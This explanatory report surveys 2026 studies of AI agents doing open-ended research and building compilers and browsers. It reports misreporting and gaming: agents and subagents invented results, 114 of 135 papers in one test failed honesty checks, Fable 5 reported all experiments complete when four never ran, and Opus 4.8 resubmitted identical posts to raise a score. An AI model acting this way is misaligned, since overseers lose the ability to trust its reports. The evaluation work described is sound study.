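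Three runs per agent on one task cannot show that Claude models generally avoid gaming and GPT models do not, and the researchers do not claim this. Opus 4.8 memorized nothing in the Quran study, but it was also the model that resubmitted identical blog posts in Arcadia's rerun. In the Quran study it worked alone, so it had no rivals to beat, and it had nothing to gain from resubmitting a program because the score would be the same every time.

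## Six days on an open research question with no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave each agent a research question, a budget and several days to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had no score to improve, unlike the workers in Arcadia's blog post, which spent most of their run trying to raise one. The agents handled the engineering well, but the expert graders rejected both papers.

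### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings or remember them from training. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

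The method also avoids a narrow metric. On a task like the nanoGPT speedrun, someone has already decided what counts as progress. In open-ended research, the agent has to choose its own hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognize when to start again.

Other developers have tested research agents by sending their papers to blind peer review, which depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Agents also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If ten papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 65% of the time.

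Both main runs used Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, a Linux machine and web access, and could start subagents. The deadline was 120 hours, later extended by 24. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought large enough to answer them.

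### Two questions and two rejections

One question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who asked whether changes to a language model's weights could isolate, measure and control its personality traits. The other came from a group led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls, ignores harmless changes in the data, and uses a property specific to this kind of model.

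| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 of 6 (reject)** | **1 of 6 (strong reject)** |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, and nine predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. The agents reviewed the literature, debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce the results. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw.

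Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also made some minor findings that interested the reviewers. For example, a model can pick up the style associated with harmful fine-tuning without starting to give harmful answers.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The agents tended to begin with attractive claims and drop them when the experiments failed. Opus 4.8 had behaved very differently in Arcadia's rerun, where it had a score to raise.

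### Good ideas dropped after weak tests

The agent studying personality traits planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It saw some positive results from the first method after five hours and never tried the other two. It also aimed to show that trained traits would affect behavior that the training had not targeted, but gave this up after one early test showed no effect. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

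These tests were too weak to justify dropping an idea that failed, though doing so is often sensible. The agents dropped ideas after trying them on small datasets that were synthetic or chosen by hand, much as weaker agents on the speedrun abandoned a method after one bad seed. Because these agents tried their most ambitious hypotheses first, the weak tests left them with the least interesting ones.

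David Africa, who graded the personality paper, saw no principled reason for the five traits the agent had chosen, which included cheerfulness and caution. He also thought the paper's main measure might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many words typical of that trait the model used. A model trained on cheerful text would probably score well even if it had learned only the vocabulary.

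The TabPFN agent found no signal inside the model that worked better than simpler methods, and it argued that the model's internals offered no advantage. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts cannot rule out every other signal. But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent's individual results may therefore have been right, even though they did not support such a broad conclusion.

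This is a form of goal drift, because the agent was told to build a detector and ended up arguing that the requested kind would not work. The task may have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. A paper about negative results was one of the few ways to finish.

The agent did offer a simpler detector that looked only at TabPFN's predictions. It beat two published methods on synthetic data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.60 on real data. Nguyen considered the detector essentially a copy of existing work.

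### Criticism answered with caveats

Each agent could ask a subagent to review its paper. The subagent saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and in 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It also identified many of the flaws the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion about TabPFN's internals.

The agents made poor use of this advice. The reviews listed both fundamental and minor problems, and the agents treated them as about equally important. When a review questioned the basis of the work, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a qualification instead of designing a better experiment. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

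In a scored search, a flat score curve is a sign of stagnation. This run had no score, and each draft the agents produced was more careful than the last, so a supervisor could easily have mistaken the revisions for progress on the question.

The AI reviews were also too generous. The subagent mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite harsher reviews from other tools.

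Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case their reviews could help train better research agents. These two runs can't establish that. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A simple further test would be to give the same reviewer the human authors' papers.

Neither agent started over after the repeated rejections. Both could have given the question to a subagent with an empty context window, but they rarely used subagents this way. The personality agent did test a new method for nine hours on three GPUs during the extra day, but the method failed. Cai and colleagues found that fresh histories and parallel attempts helped agents on scored tasks, so a harness that forced such restarts might help here too. But without a score, someone would still have to judge which attempt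 was most promising.

### Unspent budgets and ignored rules

The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 in model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Both had instructions to use what remained, and both often checked their spending and the time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

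Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had little sense of how much they could do in the time. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The agents also broke rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when NeurIPS allows nine, which would have led to rejection without review. Only one agent used its credit for refine.ink, the best of the outside review tools. The personality paper had no charts in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15 figures. Both papers remained hard to read even after the researchers asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly.

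In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents stop exploring too early, so they barred agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours. The rule was easy to evade because a subagent could lift the ban if it judged that the main agent had explored enough. A fixed waiting period would have prevented early writing, but it could not have made the agents use the time well.

### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

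To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, with the same time and model budget. If the agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with the review.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and began larger experiments on its best candidate only when little money remained. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it made no new contribution.

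The agent did better in one respect, finding and using real data that had changed in the way the question described. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. The two harnesses led to opposite budgeting mistakes, and the experiments were inadequate even when the whole budget was spent, so unspent money cannot be the main reason the papers failed.

### How much two papers can prove

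Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. In the survey before the runs, the median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. At that rate, two papers would both fail 49% of the time. The low grades and detailed logs provide more information than the rejection count, but they come from only two questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", which suggests that his own solution influenced what he looked for. The reviewers were also coauthors of the evaluation, and a member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, had helped write the original TabPFN paper.

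These are good reasons to doubt a difference of one point on a six-point scale. They matter less for the broad verdict, because anyone can check whether a paper is too long, has no charts or draws a general conclusion from six attempts. A stronger design would mix the agent's paper with human papers on the same question and ask outside experts to grade them without knowing which one the agent wrote.

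*A Society of AI Scientists*, a larger study of a different kind of work, used blinded reviewers. Torres summarizes it in *No. 036* (2026) of the newsletter The Hallway Track. Its 936 agents produced 936 studies over twelve weeks, which the reviewers scored higher than recent human preprints for rigor and measured claims but lower for novelty and significance. Preprints are a lower standard than papers at a top conference, but the result still makes it less likely that Africa and Nguyen gave low marks for significance only because they knew the author was an AI.

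The harness may also be at fault. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story in *Nature*, reports that Cong Lu, who helped create the automated research system the AI Scientist, found the study interesting but thought the agents had too few guardrails. Lu thought a more restrictive harness would easily fix some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, replied that his team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had even extended the deadline.

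Lu is probably right about some of the failures. Software can count pages, enforce a minimum period of exploration and require an agent to use its review credit. It is much less clear how a harness would stop an agent from choosing unconvincing data. Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the harness after the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and missed the main problems.

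The bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, because the two papers were similar in quality despite the large difference in resets. But the run with more resets received the lower grade, and one run per question is too few to rule out an effect.

The team's expectations could have affected how it designed the study and read the logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on superintelligence. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were too attached to their first conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan want to include people who disagree with them on the core team for future evaluations.

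They plan to run shadow evaluations regularly. The paper names GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as the models for the next round, but all three already have successors.

### Newer models on fifteen scientific problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested some of those successors on a related task in October (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About half of the problems had no single number to improve. One of these was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results fail.

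Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents received all of the scientists' conditions for a successful paper at the start. The conditions covered honesty, completeness and scientific quality. Nine agents each wrote one paper on each problem. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 85 papers, the agent reported numbers that contradicted its own records, and in 68 it claimed work it had not done.

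| | Papers that passed the honesty check | Scientific and completeness conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% |

Newer models clearly did better, and strict grading partly explains why no paper passed overall. A paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 30 conditions would meet all 30 only 21% of the time. Most of the 135 papers lacked some required file, such as a plan written before the experiments. When Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the conditions for scientific quality, they passed four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, three of Opus 5.5's and none of Opus 4.8's.

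The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which may favor its own work. It graded each paper four times, which reduces random error but would not remove such a bias. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, notes that the grader also had to justify each verdict in writing and cite evidence, so a person can check its decisions.

In the October test, nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers claimed work that it had not done. This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to misrepresent results. But the tests differed. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its code as a failure, whether or not it was deliberate. The TabPFN paper might also have failed by that standard, because Nguyen noticed that its main text and appendix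 described different detectors.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted weak checks of its own work. Fable 5, for instance, wrote a program to confirm that it had finished all its experiments, but the program used an incomplete list. It reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run. In 34 of the runs, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and wrote about the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, as the agents in the shadow evaluations had done.

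It isn't clear how far these observations apply to the newest models. Lee and colleagues say the 64 runs cover all nine agents, but they drew the runs from 105 papers, the number seven agents would have produced.

More time did not seem to help. The agents had no time limit, and a program restarted them up to five times unless they judged their work complete, yet they averaged only about 14 hours per paper. When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, longer runs met no more of the conditions than shorter ones. This is only weak evidence about the effect of extra time, since agents may work longer on harder problems.

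### What a final paper leaves out

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra ran four machine-learning projects with a chain of six agents that covered research from start to finish. Three projects failed while the agents were building or evaluating the ideas. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

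Trehan and Chopra's agents also lost track of context on long tasks and designed weak experiments. But they declared success despite obvious failures, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations qualified their claims so heavily that they ended up claiming little. A reviewer who sees only the final paper may trust the cautious one more, though neither kind of agent has answered the research question.

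*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes ResearchArena, a test in which each of 117 agent-written papers received four reviews. One review was based on the paper alone. The other three came from agents that could also see the code and results. These agents compared the reported numbers with the experimental files and looked up the references online. They had read-only access to the files, so they could not accidentally repair the work they were judging.

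Two of the researchers then inspected each paper, its files and its reviews together. They checked only its integrity, because they could verify reported numbers against the results file, whereas novelty is a matter of opinion. This kind of review would catch many of the false claims that Lee and colleagues found, but it would do much less to expose the main weaknesses of the shadow-evaluation papers, whose numbers mostly came from real but poorly chosen experiments.

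*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) argues that reviewers should start with the code because authors control what a manuscript emphasizes and can leave out failed experiments. For a long agent run, the code may not be enough. The code can show that the personality agent tested one method, but only the plan and log show that it had intended to test three and stopped after five hours.

Reading such logs is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan say their team spent more than a hundred hours on them, while the automated grading in Lee and colleagues' test took about half an hour per paper. A short review during the run could be more useful than a thorough one at the end. After 14 hours, a reviewer could have seen that the TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its ideas on weak evidence, and told it to test them properly while most of its time and money remained.

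## Agents changing a whole codebase: a compiler and a web browser

One person could have reviewed the six ideas that the TabPFN agent tried, but nobody can review every change when a team of agents writes hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Two such teams built a C compiler and a web browser in early 2026. They relied mostly on tests and existing software to check their work.

### What changes when the search space grows

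The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch edits one file and reads one score, so a change in the score can be traced to a specific edit. When several agents work on a codebase, they may merge dozens of changes between two runs of the full test suite. If a test then fails, the cause could be any of those changes, or two of them in combination.

A change can also improve the part it was meant for and break something else. In an account published by O'Reilly, a developer asked parallel agents to repair 15 reusable prompts for Claude Code. The agents rewrote 13 and made three of those worse, which the developer noticed only by reading them. One agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented what the step was for. Another had made a prompt's description so precise that Claude Code stopped matching it to real users' vague, misspelled requests. A test suite would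 have caught these faults only if someone had thought to test for them.

An agent can't hold all of a large codebase in its context at once. At roughly ten tokens a line, 100,000 lines come to about a million tokens, so an agent reads the parts that seem relevant and relies on notes for the rest. People also work on codebases without knowing all of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One proposed change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

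Small risks add up over a long campaign. If each of 200 merged changes has an independent 1% chance of containing an undetected fault, the chance that none of them does is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

and the expected number of faults is two. With 2,000 changes, the expected number is 20. To have an even chance of no faults after 2,000 changes, a team would have to reduce the risk per change to about one in 2,900. That is hard to achieve, so a long campaign also needs ways to find faults that are already in the code.

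### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in Rust. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted one that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access, and the only outside code they could use was Rust's standard library.

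Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the database PostgreSQL, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that starts up on three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini used a short script to run each agent in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) and start a new session whenever the last one ended. The agents had no central coordinator. To claim a task, an agent named it in a text file that it added to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted the claim. Every session began with an empty context window, so Carlini told the agents to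 keep progress files for later sessions.

He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He limited the test output to a few lines so that it would not fill the context window. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell whether it had broken something.

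This saved time but let more regressions through. An agent that runs a 10% sample of the tests has a 90% chance of missing a single test that its change broke. If all 16 agents ran independent 10% samples, at least one sample would include the broken test about 81% of the time. The agent that saw the failure would have to work out whose change had caused it.

### Using GCC to divide the work

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than one agent.

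Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A test program randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

If only one of 1,024 files is compiled badly, halving the group each time finds it in ten builds. Agents that start from different random groups can find different bugs and fix them at the same time. Halving does not work when two files cause a failure only in combination, because each half may work on its own. Finding such pairs required delta debugging, which systematically tests different combinations of files.

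Towards the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up automatic tests of every change, with stricter rules to keep broken changes out. He also tried hard to remove several of its limitations but only partly succeeded, and concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

The agents' compiler had limitations that its 99% pass rate doesn't measure. Linux needs 16-bit code to start on an x86 processor. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of it, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for this step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The compiler also generates less efficient code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

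Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Lattner thinks design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation. Carlini was uneasy about the result because it is easy to assume the job is done when the tests pass, and he worries that programmers will release software they have never checked themselves.

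### How Cursor's agents divided up a browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced a larger project in January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, its engineer Wilson Lin describes how hundreds of agents worked on a web browser called FastRender. The longest run lasted about a week, and the agents wrote more than a million lines of code.

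In Lin's first scheme, all the agents had equal roles and recorded who was doing what in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered only one task, so an agent that held one did not keep the others waiting.

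Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's write only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The code kept changing for long periods without real progress. Lin thought this happened because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

Lin's next version divided the work by role. A planner set out what to do, an executor led the work, workers carried out individual tasks, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to begin another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin then removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor now had so many duties that it did the work itself instead of delegating it, and declared the project finished too early.

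In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker receives one task and its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report noting any concerns and departures from the plan. Lin dropped the judge to keep the system simple. He had also tried an "integrator" that checked every change before merging it, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for a single agent.

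Drift remained a problem. Lin had agents regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarize their history when the context window filled up. His instructions also encouraged them to question their assumptions and change direction. In January he still found that agents needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision. He did not compare runs with and without fresh starts, but Cai and colleagues also found in experiments that clearing an agent's history helps.

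### A steady number of errors

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents worked at the peak, about 300 on each machine. At first, he required every commit to be completely correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system, because many agents abandoned their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. When he allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them within a few commits, and the number of errors stayed low and steady.

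A steady number of errors can still leave the code broken much of the time. If errors arrive at a rate λ and each lasts for a time *T*, the average number present is

$$N=\lambda T$$

Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. Suppose 1% of them stop the browser from compiling and each fault lasts six minutes. Ten faults then arrive every hour, so on average one is present at any time. If they arrive at random, the browser compiles only about 37% of the time, even though the faults never accumulate. Lin recommends a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a copy of the code and repairs it.

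### Whether the browser worked

Cursor had not prepared such a copy when it announced the project on January 14. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger checked the last 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and suspected that the browser had never worked.

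The evidence did not fully support that suspicion. At the project's peak rate, agents would have made 100 commits in six minutes. But Cursor had published a screenshot and a video of the browser without a version that others could run, so readers could not check them.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that he had fixed the build errors and that the failing automatic test was not a standard one. Willison then followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared near one of Google's buttons. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and the result was roughly the quality he had in mind.

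Critics also disputed Cursor's claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. The agents had included Taffy, a library that handles two of the main methods of page layout, and QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Lin thought an agent had added QuickJS as a temporary substitute while others worked on the project's own engine, which used a copy of a JavaScript parser he had written. At the time of the interview, JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while the engine was unfinished.

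Lin blamed his instructions, which had not specified what the agents had to write themselves. His instructions for a later run listed forbidden libraries, and he says this fixed the problem. The earlier instructions had also asked for "spec implementation", so agents spent time on features that few websites use. The agents paid too little attention to speed until he asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits.

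He also acknowledges that the first simple version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. R&D World reported that Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called the FastRender code "a tangle of spaghetti". Later that month, embedding-shapes built a smaller browser with one Codex agent in three days, and Willison tested it and was impressed. The smaller browser has 20,000 lines of Rust and uses no outside Rust libraries, while FastRender has about 1.6 million lines. FastRender attempted much more, so the comparison doesn't prove that its agents wasted their time, but it does suggest that the number of lines is a poor measure of progress.

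### Cheaper compilers and better browsers

By August, a team of agents could build a compiler for far less. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EvoX Genesis. Each agent can read the whole codebase but may change only the folder it is responsible for. A file in each folder records what the folder's code does that the rest of the program can rely on. A parent agent checks every change against this file and the tests before accepting it.

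Using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Genesis wrote a C compiler in 123.4 hours, producing 219,676 lines of Rust. The model use cost $44.38, about 1/450 of the cost of Carlini's project. The compiler passed all 220 tests in one suite and 32 of 36 in another, and it could compile the database SQLite. The two projects are not equivalent, because the tests Huang and colleagues describe do not include the Linux kernel, which gave Carlini's agents the most trouble.

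Genesis also kept a better record of regressions. Early in the project, the compiler correctly handled 61 of 100 programs from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. After repairs, it handled 93, and the other seven took too long even with Clang, an established compiler. A later version still handled all 93. However, the agents had used these 100 programs to repair the compiler, so a new set would give a better idea of how many bugs remained.

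A second Genesis project, a program that draws 3D graphics in a browser, had more trouble with regressions. During one stage, the agents fixed 39 failing test pages but broke five that had worked. The program eventually passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages, which mainly tested whether it followed the WebGL graphics standard. When Huang and colleagues compared complete scenes with reference images, only 16 of 38 pages made with the graphics library three.js matched closely enough.

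The tests can also change during the work. In another experiment, Genesis continued developing an existing compiler, starting from a log with 275 test failures. A mistake in how the tests compared results accounted for 190 of them, so the tests needed repair. But the test set also shrank from 1,870 programs to 1,820, and some of the excluded programs involved features the compiler did not support. The final compiler passed all 1,820 remaining programs, which is little evidence of how it handles the excluded features. Someone would have to review each exclusion to know whether it was justified.

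Agent-written browsers improved too. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes seven weeks in which Claude wrote a browser with its own layout and JavaScript engines; Rašić had ruled out using existing ones from the start. The agents compare their browser with Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. On the BBC's site, all 2,745 page elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić uses the browser for everyday reading, though it struggles with complex web applications.

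Rašić began with parallel agents, but they edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving conflicts. After a few days he told Claude to work on one feature at a time, reviewing and testing it before starting the next, and the conflicts stopped. Lin had solved a similar problem by dividing the work more carefully among his agents, which suits a project that has to be finished quickly, but Rašić could wait. He has never read the code, so his account is evidence that the browser works for him, but not that it is secure or easy to maintain.

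| | Carlini's compiler | Genesis compiler | FastRender | Rašić's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 219,676 | over 1 million | about 400,000, plus 500,000 of tests |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 5 days | about a week for the longest run | 7 weeks |
| Cost of model use | just under $20,000 | $44 | trillions of tokens | $7,000–10,000 at standard prices |
| Main reference | test suites and GCC | test suites and Clang | web standards and screenshots | Chromium |

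### When the old program is the test

Agents have had some of their clearest successes in rewriting existing software, because the old version can serve as the reference. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the project's 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude correct the loop when something went wrong. Sumner, whose company belongs to Anthropic, had not expected the experiment to work but decided to merge the result.

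GitHub also converted the software that runs its Copilot agent into about 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Genesis rewrote 13 parts of MESA, a program for simulating stars, for $10.64. On six test calculations, the new code's results matched the original's exactly or to within a few parts in a billion, and it ran 1.5 to 7 times as fast.

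For a program already in use, passing the tests may not be enough. Anthropic had Claude rewrite the service customers use to reach its models, and the first version of the service's core took about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that checking the new version was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that the tests don't cover. Anthropic used the old service as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences between the two.

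### Research code without a reference

Carlini's method needs a program that already does what the agents are trying to build. Agents can use GCC to check whether a file compiles correctly, and Chromium to check where a button belongs. A researcher looking for a better training method has no finished version to compare with. A test can show that the code runs and that a score went up, but not whether a different idea would have worked better.

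*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) gives agents real research code from five papers that won recognition at major AI conferences in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods (the existing methods the paper set out to improve on) but removes the new method, so the agent has to invent its own. To confirm that the prepared code worked, the researchers put the original methods back and reproduced the published scores with only small differences.

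The tasks ranged from teaching a model new categories without losing old ones to explaining predictions about time series. Each used one GPU for up to 24 hours. Together they had 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings for testing the method. The agent could run the evaluation at any time.

An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times. It beat the supplied baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. In that run it also beat the method from the original paper, so the agent could do very good research, but not reliably. If the runs were independent, one success in 15 would be consistent with a true success rate from 0.2% to 32%. Three attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

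On average, the agent produced valid results, good or bad, for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that it managed time badly, was overconfident in weak ideas and had difficulty coordinating parallel experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

All three models date from 2025, and agents have improved since. Newer models clearly did better in the October 2026 test on fifteen scientific problems. But that test did not measure whether an agent beat a published method, so we can't tell from it how much the success rate on ResearchGym would rise. The newer compilers and browsers are even weaker evidence, because the agents that built them could keep correcting their work until it matched a known answer.

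### A linter in the loop

A research loop can also go wrong when the experiment that runs differs from the one the agent designed. The developer in the O'Reilly account ran autoresearch overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine changes and lowered the validation loss by 5.9%, but experiments 30 to 38 produced no improvements worth keeping.

The developer read the logs and found that a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, changed a learning rate called `SCALAR_LR` from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved `train.py`. The agent saved 0.5 in git, but by the time it started the experiment, the file on disk contained 0.3. The agent checked only the differences recorded in git. The experiments finished normally with plausible scores, so it had no obvious reason to look further.

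The developer estimated that this wasted about four hours of computing. But the linter may not have caused the plateau. The agent kept 22.5% of its changes overall, and at that rate nine failures in a row would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Improvements also tend to become rarer as a search continues. Even so, the agent was drawing conclusions about a learning rate of 0.5 from experiments that used 0.3.

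The developer plans to add a three-line integrity check before every experiment. Such a check can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. The loop compares the hash of the version saved in git with the hash of the file it is about to run, and if they differ, it stops and reports the problem. It has to take the first hash from git because two hashes taken from the disk after the linter had changed the file would match. For a whole codebase, git can compare every tracked file this way.

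The linter could still change a file between the check and the start of the experiment. To prevent this, the loop can copy the committed version into a new folder, make the copy read-only and run the experiment from there. If the linter changes the file before the agent commits it, the hashes will match even though the value is wrong. The training program should also print the settings it is using, so the loop can compare them with the agent's plan.

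Identical files can give different results in different environments. SkyPilot's agent got better scores from the same code on faster GPUs. A loop should record the GPU model, software versions and data file hashes with every result. If any of these has changed since the best run so far, the loop should repeat that run under the new conditions before deciding whether to keep the agent's latest change.

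## Three loops built to notice when they are going wrong

Checking the files and hardware behind each result confirms which experiment produced a score, but not whether the score still measures what the researcher wants. A critic that runs when progress stalls, like the one in Amazon's work on book recommendations, can miss this problem too, because the score may still be rising. Chandran and colleagues reduced the problem by reporting several metrics, explaining in the program file why each one mattered, and having a person look for trouble between runs. But they say the agent itself never questioned the metric.

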